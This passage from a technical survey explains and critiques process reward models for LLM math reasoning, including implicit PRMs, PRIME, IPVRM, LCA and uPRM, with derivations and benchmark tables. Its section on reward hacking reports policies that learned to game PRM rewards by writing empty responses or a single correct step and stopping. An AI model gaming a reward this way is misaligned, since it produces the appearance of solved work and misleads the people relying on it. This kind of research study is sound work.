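Setlur and colleagues would accept the first half of this objection, because rewarding correct steps that made no progress is what produced the policy that rephrased every problem. They also tolerate incorrect steps on the way to a right answer. They attribute much of their gain to rewarding useful steps in failed solutions, since an outcome reward penalizes every step in those solutions.

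*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that giving positive step bonuses to wrong solutions can distort training by favouring fluent but incorrect reasoning. Its method centres the bonuses within the group of wrong solutions, which ranks those solutions against one another without rewarding failure overall.

The reply is reasonable for search and training when only the final answer matters, but not when someone needs to know whether the argument is sound. A PAV that predicted progress perfectly would penalize the first false step in the cancelling solution and strongly reward the second. A policy trained on that reward would learn to make the second mistake whenever it had made the first.

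## Implicit process rewards from outcome-trained models

The PRMs described so far learn from labels for individual steps, which require either human work or many sampled continuations. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) get step rewards from a model trained only on whether complete solutions reach the right answer. They call this model an implicit PRM.

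### The log-ratio as a value

Let π<sub>θ</sub> be the language model in training and π<sub>ref</sub> a fixed reference model, usually a copy from before training. The reward for a complete solution y is

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The constant β sets the scale. The reward is positive if training has made the solution more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.

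A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens. Stopping this sum at token t gives a number for the prefix:

$$q_t = \beta \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})}$$

Yuan and colleagues interpret q<sub>t</sub> as the value of the prefix and the increase in q<sub>t</sub> over a step as the reward for that step. The step rewards therefore add up to the reward for the whole solution.

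So far q<sub>t</sub> depends only on text already written, whereas a value should describe what happens next. The connection takes four lines. The first reverses the definition of the reward:

$$e^{r(y)/\beta} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second splits the ratio at token t, into a factor for the prefix and a factor for the continuation:

$$e^{r(y)/\beta} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{>t} \mid y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{>t} \mid y_{\le t})}$$

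The third averages over every continuation that the reference model could write. The prefix factor stays the same throughout, and the average of the continuation factor is 1, because π<sub>ref</sub> cancels and the probabilities under π<sub>θ</sub> add up to 1:

$$\sum_{y_{>t}} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{>t} \mid y_{\le t}) \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{>t} \mid y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{>t} \mid y_{\le t})} = 1$$

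Only the prefix factor remains. Taking its logarithm and multiplying by β gives q<sub>t</sub>, so the fourth line is

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{\le t})}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right]$$

Yuan and colleagues prove the same result by induction, working backwards from the last token. The proof doesn't use a loss function, so the result holds however the model was trained.

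The right-hand side is the log-mean-exponential from the entropy-regularised PRM, with η = 1/β and the model's own reward in place of the answer's correctness.

### What the result guarantees

The identity holds for any two language models that can generate the same texts, even if the training labels were random. It ensures that q<sub>t</sub> is consistent with the model's rewards for complete solutions, but not that those rewards are accurate. For q<sub>t</sub> to reflect the real chance of success, r must be accurate across the continuations of the prefix, but training fits it to labels for only a few solutions per problem.

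Yuan and colleagues argue that q<sub>t</sub> could be more accurate than Monte Carlo labels because it lies between the soft estimate, which they consider too low, and the hard estimate, which they consider too high. However, those bounds are the mean and maximum of the model's own reward, not of the true outcomes. Even if q<sub>t</sub> lies between the two estimates, it can also be further from the truth than one of them.

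The identity also limits the scale of the scores. No ratio has accumulated before the first token, so q<sub>0</sub> is zero for every problem, however hard. The average of e<sup>r/β</sup> over the reference model's solutions must then be 1. If the reference model solves a problem half the time, its correct solutions can have an average reward of at most β log 2, which is 0.035 for the β of 0.05 that Yuan and colleagues used. A sigmoid turns this into 0.509. Training can push scores past the limit on the solutions it uses, but on new solutions the scores are better suited to ranking than to estimating the probability of success.

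### Two losses and a worked example

Given a label l of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\,l \log \sigma(r(y)) - (1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(r(y))\big)$$

The second loss comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method for training language models on pairs of better and worse responses. Here each pair contains a right solution y<sup>+</sup> and a wrong solution y<sup>−</sup> to the same problem:

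$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big)$$

Cross-entropy can use any solution, while DPO needs at least one right and one wrong solution to each problem.

The table below shows invented log-probabilities for the third step of the pens solution.

| Token | log π<sub>θ</sub> | log π<sub>ref</sub> | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | −0.20 | −0.25 | +0.05 |
| − | −0.10 | −0.12 | +0.02 |
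| 9 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| = | −0.02 | −0.03 | +0.01 |
| 25 | −5.00 | −2.00 | −3.00 |

Training cut the probability of "25" from 13.5% to 0.7%, and this token accounts for nearly all of the step's total of −2.92. With β = 0.05, the step reward is −0.146. The next table uses invented totals for the other steps.

| Step | Sum of differences | Step reward | Value of the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
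| 12 × 3 = 36 | +0.60 | +0.030 | +0.030 |
| The discount is 9 | +0.20 | +0.010 | +0.040 |
| 36 − 9 = 25 | −2.92 | −0.146 | −0.106 |
| The answer is 25 | −0.40 | −0.020 | −0.126 |

The reward for the whole solution is −0.126, so the cross-entropy loss is 0.632. Before training, when every ratio was 1, the loss was 0.693. If a correct solution to the same problem had a reward of +0.050, the DPO loss for the pair would be 0.609.

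### Results in best-of-N

Yuan and colleagues trained their implicit PRMs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also served as the reference model, using eight sampled solutions to each of 33,000 problems. To test the PRMs, they used them to pick one solution to each of 500 MATH problems from 4, 16 or 64 candidates generated by one of three policies. They scored each candidate by its lowest step reward. The table gives the average accuracy over the nine combinations of policy and number of candidates.

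| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single solution, no selection | 39.1 |
| Untrained Llama log-probabilities | 45.8 |
| Monte Carlo labels, same training data | 47.8 |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | 48.4 |
| Implicit PRM, DPO | 50.4 |

The PRM with Monte Carlo labels was the team's own version of *Math-Shepherd*. Collecting its data and training it took 38.8 times as much computation as for the implicit PRM trained with cross-entropy. The abstract describes this as a saving in training data, but the team measured computation.

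Using the original Llama model's log-probabilities as scores, without any training, gave more than half of the improvement over a single solution. This helps explain why removing the reference model at test time did little or no harm. When the team kept the reference model, best-of-N took 10% to 50% more compute in total than with an ordinary PRM, depending on the size of the policy.

Further training on *Math-Shepherd* step labels did not help either. The average was 50.1% with it and 50.4% without it. Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because these labels were noisy and a different training method might have used them better.

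The implicit PRM is still a language model and can write solutions, but training it to judge made it much worse at solving problems. The DPO version solved 25.8% of the test problems, compared with 45.2% for the original Llama model.

### PRIME and updates during reinforcement learning

A fixed PRM becomes less useful as the policy changes, as happened with *Math-Shepherd* after reinforcement learning. Sampling new continuations for every round of training would take a lot of compute, but an implicit PRM can be updated using only checks of the final answer, which policy training already requires. PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards; Cui et al., 2025) therefore updates the PRM together with the policy.

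In each round, the policy generates several solutions to each problem and a program checks the answers. PRIME uses these solutions to train the implicit PRM with cross-entropy and to compute a reward for every token. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how PRIME combines the process rewards with the outcome reward using a *leave-one-out baseline*, which is the average reward of the other solutions to the same problem. If three of four solutions are right, the outcome part is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 for each right solution and 0 − 1 = −1 for the wrong one. The process part varies by token within a solution.

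*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared PRIME with GRPO, a common method that rewards each solution only for its outcome relative to the others. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Before RL | GRPO | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.6 | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.7 | 33.5 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
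| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3 | 9.8 | 9.2 |

PRIME did better than GRPO with both Qwen models and worse with both Llama models. All the differences are below one point, and Gao and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so the table doesn't show a reliable advantage for either method.

PRIME's loss requires outcomes that are either right or wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) avoids this requirement by training the implicit PRM on pairs of attempts at a task, with the previous policy as the reference model.

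### Weak error location and surface tokens

Zhang and colleagues tested whether implicit step rewards correctly locate errors. Two 7-billion-parameter implicit PRMs, EurusPRM-Stage1 and EurusPRM-Stage2, scored about 31% on *ProcessBench*. *Stop Summation* (2025) lists the original *Math-Shepherd* model, which was trained on Monte Carlo labels, at 31.5%, while the classifier trained on human labels scored 56.5%. Training on outcomes alone therefore removed the need for Monte Carlo labels but located errors no better than *Math-Shepherd*.

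A likely reason for this weakness comes from work on reward models that score whole responses. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which apply a linear layer to the final hidden state. Both kinds used the same base models, data and pairwise loss.

Razin and colleagues studied how explicit and implicit reward models generalize by calculating how one training update on a pair of responses changes the reward for a new response. They assumed that the update changes only the output layer. An explicit model's reward for the new response then rises if that response's hidden state is more similar to the better training response's hidden state than to the worse one's. The new response's wording affects this change only through the hidden state.

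For an implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. For a new token a in context c<sub>a</sub> and a token b of the better training response in context c<sub>b</sub>, the similarity of the two contexts' hidden states is multiplied by

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - \pi_\theta(a \mid c_b) - \pi_\theta(b \mid c_a) + \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid c_a)\,\pi_\theta(v \mid c_b)$$

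Suppose the contexts are the same, and the model gives "27" a probability of 0.5, "twenty-seven" 0.4 and one other token 0.1. If the better training response contains "27", the coefficient is +0.42 for a new response with "27" but −0.48 for one with "twenty-seven". Rewarding one way of writing the answer lowers the reward for the other, because raising the probability of one token takes probability from the other.

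Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer statements of agreement, using four hand-written responses that agreed and four that disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, while the implicit ones were about 2% accurate, far worse than guessing.

The effect also appeared with ordinary training data, in experiments with six models of up to 8 billion parameters. After training on mathematics, the explicit and implicit models were both 97% accurate on similar test data. On another mathematics dataset, which Razin and colleagues treat as a change in wording, the explicit models reached 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%. After training on general chat data, however, the implicit models were more accurate on mathematics and code, at 72.0% compared with 62.1% for the explicit models.

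An implicit model can recognise right answers without learning to write them, contrary to an older explanation. Razin and colleagues tested this on a task in which a model judges whether a route through a graph visits every node once and returns to its start. The implicit model identified the valid route with 99.3% accuracy but couldn't produce any valid routes itself. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues' implicit PRMs improved the choice of solutions while becoming worse at writing them.

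*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap on agent tasks such as web navigation and text games. Choosing among five attempts with an explicit reward model gave an average score of 61.5, compared with 54.7 with an implicit one and 52.7 without selection. However, the explicit model was trained on step labels from a tree search, so the gap can't be attributed solely to how the reward is read out.

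### Training and use don't match

Gao and colleagues identify another problem specific to step scores. An implicit PRM's loss depends only on the reward for the complete solution, but users then divide that reward among the steps. In the pens example, the penalty of −3.00 fell on "25". If it had fallen on the first "12" or on a line break, the total and the loss would have been the same, but the step rewards would have indicated the wrong place.

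This is consistent with the identity, which holds for every such division. If the model assigned the right reward to every possible solution, those rewards would determine the probability of every token. But with only eight solutions per problem, few are likely to share more than an opening, so the data do little to determine where the penalty belongs. The model can then penalize formatting or other features that happen to accompany failure.

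Their remedy, the *Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model* (IPVRM), keeps the log-ratio but trains it at every token. It first divides the value by the length of the prefix, so that long prefixes don't get large scores merely from having more tokens:

$$\bar{v}_t = \frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})}$$

Every prefix of a solution with T tokens then gets the label l of the final answer:

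$$L_{\text{IPVRM}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[l\log\sigma(\bar{v}_t - m) + (1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(\bar{v}_t+m)\big)\Big]$$

The margin m pushes the scores of successful and failed solutions apart. Gao and colleagues set m to 5, so a prefix of a failed solution contributes a loss of 5.01 if its score is 0 and 0.69 if its score is −5.

The label is in effect a Monte Carlo label from a single continuation, the rest of the solution. Every prefix of the pens solution gets the label 0, including the correct first two steps. Other solutions that begin with "12 × 3 = 36" and succeed give that prefix the label 1, and over many solutions the prefix's labels average out to its value. Uesato and colleagues trained their ORM on the same target. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes corrected later in a solution make these labels noisy.

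### IPVRM under two scoring protocols

For *ProcessBench*, a log-ratio can be turned into a step score in two ways. The prefix protocol applies a sigmoid to the value of the whole prefix, and the step-only protocol applies it to the current step's reward. A score below 0.5 means that the prefix value or the step reward, respectively, is negative. Both protocols flag the error in the pens example. If the first two steps had added up to +0.20, however, the value after step 3 would still be +0.054, and only the step-only protocol would flag the error.

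The table gives the F1 scores with Qwen3-0.6B as the base model.

| Method | Prefix protocol | Step-only protocol |
|---|---|---|
| DPO reward model | 23.2 | 27.8 |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | 23.8 | 25.4 |
| IPVRM | 32.1 | 39.1 |

IPVRM is ahead under both protocols. But Gao and colleagues use the step-only protocol for their main results, which doesn't quite fit their argument. The IPVRM loss trains the value of the prefix, whereas the step-only score is the difference between two such values before they are divided by length. The prefix score does 7 points worse than the step-only score, even though the loss trains it more directly.

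The improvement is also smaller with a stronger base model. On Qwen3-8B, the step-only scores were 45.6% for IPVRM, 42.2% for the implicit PRM, and 45.3% for a token-level reward model with explicit scores, trained on pairs of solutions. In best-of-N, IPVRM raised the average from 25.1% to 28.1% on the smaller Qwen model, but only from 46.7% to 46.8% on the larger one.

Part of the gap on *ProcessBench* may come from formatting. The reward models were trained on solutions divided into labelled actions such as "assess", "advance" and "verify", but the benchmark's solutions have no such structure. Gao and colleagues therefore treat *ProcessBench* as a test on unfamiliar formats and best-of-N as a test on familiar ones.

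They also varied which prefixes counted most in the loss. On Qwen3-0.6B, emphasizing early prefixes raised the *ProcessBench* score from 39.1% to 40.1% but lowered best-of-N accuracy on MATH from 45.2% to 43.1%. Emphasizing late prefixes lowered the *ProcessBench* score to 37.2% and raised best-of-N accuracy to 46.5%. Again, the training choice that improved one score lowered the other, this time with the same labels and model.

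### Using the prefix values in reinforcement learning

A single pass of a language model gives probabilities for every possible next token, so an implicit model can compute the reward for writing "27" even when the policy wrote "25". Gao and colleagues use this in *distribution-level reinforcement learning* (DistRL), which also updates the policy on likely tokens it did not choose. They include only tokens with a probability of at least 10%, which leaves an average of 1.33 candidates per position.

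DistRL with IPVRM averaged 16.7% on Qwen3-0.6B and 37.7% on Qwen3-8B, compared with 15.2% and 34.4% for PRIME. It also outperformed PRIME and GRPO on both Llama models by 0.5 to 1.1 points. Most of the improvement on the smaller Qwen model came from the reward model, since GRPO with IPVRM reached 16.3%.

Updating IPVRM during training was unstable at first. On the smaller Llama model, its accuracy quickly fell to roughly chance, and the policy did worse than with a fixed reward model. The cause was label imbalance, since almost all of the policy's solutions to an easy problem are correct. One remedy weights each correct solution by the share of incorrect ones, and each incorrect solution by the share of correct ones. If nine of ten solutions are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 0.1 and the incorrect one gets 0.9, so both groups count equally. The other remedy shifts the decision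 boundary according to the problem's success rate. Together, they raised the result on Qwen3-0.6B from 15.4% to 16.7%.

The rewards for single tokens remain poor predictors of success. Gao and colleagues took 2,500 possible next tokens in MATH solutions, had the policy finish the solution once from each token, and compared the result with the token's reward. The correlation was only 0.02. The accumulated value of the prefix predicted the result better, with an AUC of 0.64 (guessing gives 0.5). They therefore describe the token reward as a local training signal, and their method still relies on checked answers to judge the whole solution.

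## Learning step scores without step labels

Gao and colleagues attributed implicit PRMs' difficulty in locating errors partly to a loss that scores only whole solutions. Learnable Credit Assignment (LCA), the method in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, also trains only on final answers, but it uses an ordinary step classifier instead of log-ratios and changes how the step scores enter the loss. *Credit assignment* means working out which steps are responsible for an outcome. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that when only outcomes are known, any test of a step's validity has to rely on how the step changes the distribution of outcomes.

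### Solutions as bags of prefixes

LCA treats the problem as *multiple instance learning*, in which the training data are bags of instances and only the bags have labels. A bag is positive if and only if at least one of its instances is positive. In a typical application, a classifier must learn which regions of medical slides look abnormal from labels that indicate only whether each slide contains an abnormality.

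In LCA, the bag is a solution and the instances are its prefixes. A prefix is positive if it contains an error, so the prefixes of the pens solution have the labels 0, 0, 1 and 1. A solution is faulty if and only if one of its prefixes is:

$$y = \max(y_1, \ldots, y_T)$$

The classifier outputs an error probability p<sub>t</sub> after each step, so a high score now indicates a likely error. A pooling function combines these probabilities into one probability p̂ for the solution, and the loss is the cross-entropy between p̂ and the final answer's label, which is 1 for a wrong answer.

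Max pooling, the obvious choice, turns the PRM into an ORM. An error in one prefix is also in every longer prefix, so the last prefix always has the same label as the whole solution. The classifier can therefore minimize the loss by judging only the last prefix and giving all earlier ones an error probability of zero. Max pooling also trains only on the highest-scoring prefix, so once the last prefix dominates, the earlier scores are not corrected. In the LCA experiments with max pooling, predictions on 1,024 wrong-answer solutions stayed near zero until the final step and then rose sharply. F1 on the MATH part of *ProcessBench* first improved and then collapsed.

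### Softmax-weighted pooling

LCA instead takes a weighted average in which prefixes with higher error probabilities get larger weights:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

The temperature α controls how much the weights differ. As α approaches 0, the result approaches the maximum, and as α grows, it approaches the mean. The table shows the results of applying four pooling rules to possible predictions for the pens solution.

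| Error probabilities | Mean | α = 1 | α = 0.2 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 (the true labels) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 (collapsed) | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (every step flagged) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The maximum gives the collapsed predictions the same result as the true labels. With α = 1, the collapsed predictions have a loss of 0.74 and the true labels a loss of 0.31, so training favours flagging step 3 as well. But flagging every step reduces the loss to zero. The classifier can't learn from a faulty solution alone that the first two steps are fine. It has to learn this from faultless solutions with similar openings, which push down the error probabilities for those steps.

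The team treats the weights as constants when computing the update. Otherwise, the update would further raise the error probabilities of prefixes that already have high ones, and an early wrong guess could reinforce itself. In a test with Qwen3-4B, this raised the *ProcessBench* score from 62.5% to 64.3%.

### The consistency theorem and the temperature

The paper proves that, for a small enough α, the expected loss has a unique minimum at which every prefix gets its true label, apart from prefixes that occur with probability zero. It also proves that if the loss of a sequence of classifiers approaches this minimum, their predictions converge in probability to the true labels.

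Both theorems assume that a solution's label is exactly the maximum of its prefix labels, and that no solution has more than N steps. They also need a constant M such that, for every set S of error-free prefixes that occurs at all,

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{solution is faulty and contains a prefix from } S]}{\Pr[\text{solution is faultless and contains a prefix from } S]} \le M$$

This last assumption, which the paper calls mild, fails on problems the policy never solves, because correct openings then occur only in faulty solutions. The theorems also describe the expected loss over all possible solutions, and the paper acknowledges that they don't show that actual training reaches the minimum.

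The proof requires α to be below 1/(2(u + 1)), where u is the solution of ue<sup>u</sup> = (N − 1)/e. This limit is 0.5 for one-step solutions and about 0.24 for ten-step ones, and a second condition lowers it further when M is large. The main experiments used α = 1, so the proof doesn't cover them.

The pens problem shows what can go wrong at that temperature. Suppose the classifier already outputs the true labels for the faulty solution and for a faultless four-step solution that starts the same way. With α = 1, the faulty solution pushes the error probability of "12 × 3 = 36" up with a strength of 0.18, and the faultless one pushes it down with a strength of 0.25. If there are more than 1.4 faulty solutions for every faultless one, training raises the error probability of this correct step. With α = 0.2, that would take more than 74 faulty solutions for every faultless one. At the higher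 temperature, the score therefore depends partly on how often the policy fails after a step, which makes it more like a value.

With a very small α, by contrast, nearly all the weight goes to one prefix, and the other faulty prefixes get little training. The team tried twenty values of α from 0.1 to 2.0 and chose the one with the highest F1 on the MATH part of *ProcessBench*. As α rose, scores fell on GSM8K and rose on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

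### A comparison on shared data

The team trained models with LCA and five other methods, starting from the same two base models. Four of the six methods used the same *Math-Shepherd* solutions. OmegaPRM and SCAN need their own sampling procedures, so the team generated a comparable amount of data for them from the same problems. The table gives average F1 on *ProcessBench*.

| Method | Source of labels | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
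|---|---|---|---|
| LCA | final answers | 37.6 | 40.2 |
| PQM | Monte Carlo | 30.2 | 38.1 |
| Implicit PRM | final answers | 30.9 | 32.5 |
| OmegaPRM | Monte Carlo | 25.3 | 30.8 |
| SCAN | Monte Carlo | 25.9 | 29.1 |
| Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | 21.8 | 27.8 |

LCA has the highest average with both models, although it uses no sampled continuations. But its lead over PQM with the Qwen model is small and comes from the easier problems. PQM scored higher on OlympiadBench (28.5% to 26.2%) and Omni-MATH (24.5% to 19.9%). The lead shrinks from 2.1 points to 1.0 without the MATH part, which the team used to choose the temperature. In best-of-N on 500 MATH problems, LCA averaged 55.2%, compared with 54.2% for SCAN and 50.2% for majority voting.

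The ranking of the other methods depends on the setup. When the LCA team ran SCAN with continuations sampled from an older 7-billion-parameter LLemma model, it scored about half of what Ding and colleagues reported with Qwen completers. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained several methods from Qwen3-4B. SCAN scored 61.7%, compared with 41.5% for an implicit PRM trained on 197,000 solutions. AutoPSV, which derives step scores from changes in an outcome verifier's confidence, scored 45.3% when trained on the same outcome labels. With only 3,200 solutions, the implicit PRM fell to 26.7% and AutoPSV to 28.6%.

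The comparison also omits *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a simpler method with a higher reported score. *FreePRM* copies the final answer's label to every step, so all four steps of the pens solution are labeled "wrong". To limit the damage from false labels, the classifier divides its probability among "right", "wrong" and a third option called the *buffer*. If it assigns these options probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 for the correct first step, adding the buffer's probability to that of "wrong" reduces the loss from 2.30 to 0.22. If training always added the buffer, the classifier could put all its probability there and learn nothing, so training adds it only some of the time, at random.

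With the same Qwen base model and the *Math-Shepherd* solutions, FreePRM scored 53.0%. This result may not be very stable, since the score was 49.1% with a fifth of the data and only 41.7% with two fifths. Much of the gain came from giving the last step three times the weight of the others. With a fifth of the data, this raised the score from 34.3% to 49.1%, while larger weights did worse. Sun and colleagues compared these weights on *ProcessBench* itself.

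### Faulty solutions with right answers

LCA's basic assumption fails when a solution reaches the right answer through a faulty step. The solution with cancelling errors gets the label 0, and training then lowers the error probabilities of its two false steps.

To measure the effect, the team built a set of 30,000 PRM800K solutions with accurate labels. They used the human annotations to mark each solution as faulty or faultless, then discarded the positions of the errors. LCA, trained on this set from Qwen3-4B with α = 0.2, scored 64.3%, close to a classifier trained on all the step labels. The team then replaced up to 20% of the faultless solutions with faulty ones labelled as faultless. Replacing 20% lowered the score to 62.0%.

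This is a small loss, but false labels may be much more common on hard problems, as the *ProcessBench* annotations for Omni-MATH suggest.

On *Math-Shepherd* data, LCA scores 16 points lower than the classifier trained on PRM800K from the same Qwen model, which reaches 56.5%, and the paper lists this gap as a limitation. Since false labels had so little effect in the noise test, the difference between 40.2% and 64.3% probably comes mostly from the base model and the solutions. The 64.3% result also doesn't remove the need for human checking, because a person has to read every step to certify a solution as faultless.

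The best temperature was 0.2 in this cleaner setting and 0.03 on a multi-subject dataset with similarly accurate labels. On the multi-subject dataset, LCA scored 46.0%, compared with 49.5% with step labels. The theoretical case for small temperatures thus seems to hold better when the labels satisfy the theory's assumptions. The paper only sketches an extension to solutions that retract earlier steps.

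### Chains of states and the first-error likelihood

Pooling isn't the only way to connect step scores to the final answer. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* estimates two probabilities for each step, the probability b<sub>t</sub> that it breaks a valid solution and the probability c<sub>t</sub> that it repairs a faulty one. If g<sub>t</sub> is the probability that the solution is valid after step t, then

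$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-b_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,c_t, \qquad g_0 = 1$$

The final answer supplies the label for the last g<sub>t</sub>, and the training signal passes back through the chain to every earlier step. A wrong answer still doesn't show which step introduced the error, so the method also uses human step labels from a fifth of PRM800K.

If repairs are impossible, every c<sub>t</sub> is 0 and the last g<sub>t</sub> is the product of the probabilities that each step is sound. The *first-error likelihood* makes the same assumption. Let r<sub>t</sub> be the PRM's probability that step t is correct. The probability that the first error is at step j, with j = T + 1 meaning no error, is

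$$p(j) = \begin{cases} (1-r_j)\prod_{t<j} r_t & \text{if } j \le T \\ \prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t & \text{if } j = T+1 \end{cases}$$

For the pens solution, scores of 0.98, 0.96, 0.05 and 0.50 give probabilities of 0.020, 0.039, 0.894 and 0.024 that the first error is at step 1, 2, 3 or 4, respectively, and 0.024 that there is no error. When a human has marked the first error at step j, the loss is −log p(j), which is 0.112 for step 3. This equals the ordinary cross-entropy summed over the steps up to and including the first error.

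### Training with no labels

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses the same likelihood without human labels or known answers. The method, uPRM, gets its training signal from an existing language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To test whether step 3 is the first error in the pens solution, a program writes "+" after the first two steps and "−" after the third. It then reads the probabilities that the language model gives these markers and adds their logarithms:

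$$S(j) = \mathbb{1}[j \le T]\,\log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^{+}$$

With marker probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is −0.69. The score is the logarithm of the first-error likelihood, computed with the language model's probabilities instead of the PRM's.

uPRM places about 13 marked solutions one after another in a single text, so that the earlier ones act as examples for the later ones. Scoring each solution alone would only reproduce the language model's separate judgements. A set of markers scores well if the language model can easily predict each marker from those before it. The model already has some knowledge of mathematics, so markers that reflect actual correctness should be easier to predict than arbitrary ones.

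The PRM starts from the same language model, with a small set of trainable weights and a new head for the step scores. For each solution, the PRM samples a first-error position from p(j). Reinforcement learning uses the joint score of these positions as the reward, and an entropy bonus stops the PRM from settling on one position too early. After training, the PRM scores each solution separately.

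However, patterns other than correctness are predictable, so the joint score was also high when the markers labeled the first step wrong in every solution or found no error in any. The team added a penalty that applies when more than about three quarters of the predictions fall into these two classes.

uPRM is trained on solutions from PRM800K, without any labels. Lightman and colleagues selected many of these solutions using known answers and a PRM trained on human labels, so the data still reflect some supervision.

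### How well uPRM finds errors

The table compares uPRM on *ProcessBench* with two ways of using the same 14-billion-parameter model as a judge, and with the smaller classifier trained on human labels. Sun and colleagues list the results for written judgements, which use a majority vote.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, marker probabilities | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
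| uPRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 | 48.4 |
| Judge, written judgements | 69.3 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 41.3 | 52.2 |
| Classifier trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Training on the joint score improved the average by 11 points over the first judge, which scores each solution separately and can't write anything before its verdict. But the same language model did better than uPRM when it could write out its judgements. uPRM's advantage is speed, since it scores all steps in one pass. The abstract's "up to 15%" refers to the rise in accuracy on faulty Omni-MATH solutions, from 19% to 34%.

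In best-of-8 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, uPRM averaged 60.1%, and a PRM with the same architecture trained on human labels averaged 60.0%. All ten PRMs in that comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so it is weak evidence of their quality. The largest gain over majority voting, 6.9 points, came from a tree search with a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy. The same search made results worse with larger policies.

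### A difference in reward hacking

The team also used uPRM and its human-labelled counterpart as the only source of reward in reinforcement learning, scoring each solution by approximately its lowest step score. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks when trained with uPRM rewards, compared with 43.2% when the reward came from checking final answers.

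With the human-labelled PRM, every policy eventually learned to write empty or nearly empty responses, which the PRM scored highly. Both Qwen mathematics models completed training with uPRM without this failure, but the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B learned to exploit uPRM by writing one correct step and stopping. When asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it split the equation into its two cases, gave no answer and received a reward of 0.99. A score for correctness allows this because a single correct step contains no error.

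To find out why the two PRMs failed differently, the team used uPRM to label the PRM800K steps and trained another PRM on those labels with supervised learning. With this PRM, the policy no longer wrote empty responses, but it learned to put its whole solution into one long step. The team concludes that the kind of reward hacking depends mainly on the labels, not on whether the PRM was trained with reinforcement learning.

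## GenPRM and ThinkPRM, which write a critique before scoring

A step classifier scores a step without writing anything first, and the comparison with uPRM suggested that this lowers accuracy. Two teams trained small models to write a critique before scoring. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced ThinkPRM, and *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the GenPRM verifier.

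### The score after a critique

Let x<sub>t</sub> be the prefix that ends in step t. A step classifier computes its score, r<sub>t</sub> = σ(w · h<sub>t</sub>), in one pass through the network and gives the same number every time. A generative verifier φ first samples a critique v, one token at a time. Its score is the probability of the verdict "yes" after both the prefix and the critique:

$$v \sim p_\phi(\cdot \mid x_t), \qquad r_t = p_\phi(\text{yes} \mid x_t, v)$$

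The critique can contain intermediate results, which the network uses as input when it computes the verdict. For step 3 of the pens solution, the critique might be: "The full price is 36 and the discount is 9. Subtracting, 36 − 9 = 27. The step gives 25, so it is incorrect." After this text, "yes" is a very unlikely next token, so the score might be 0.02.

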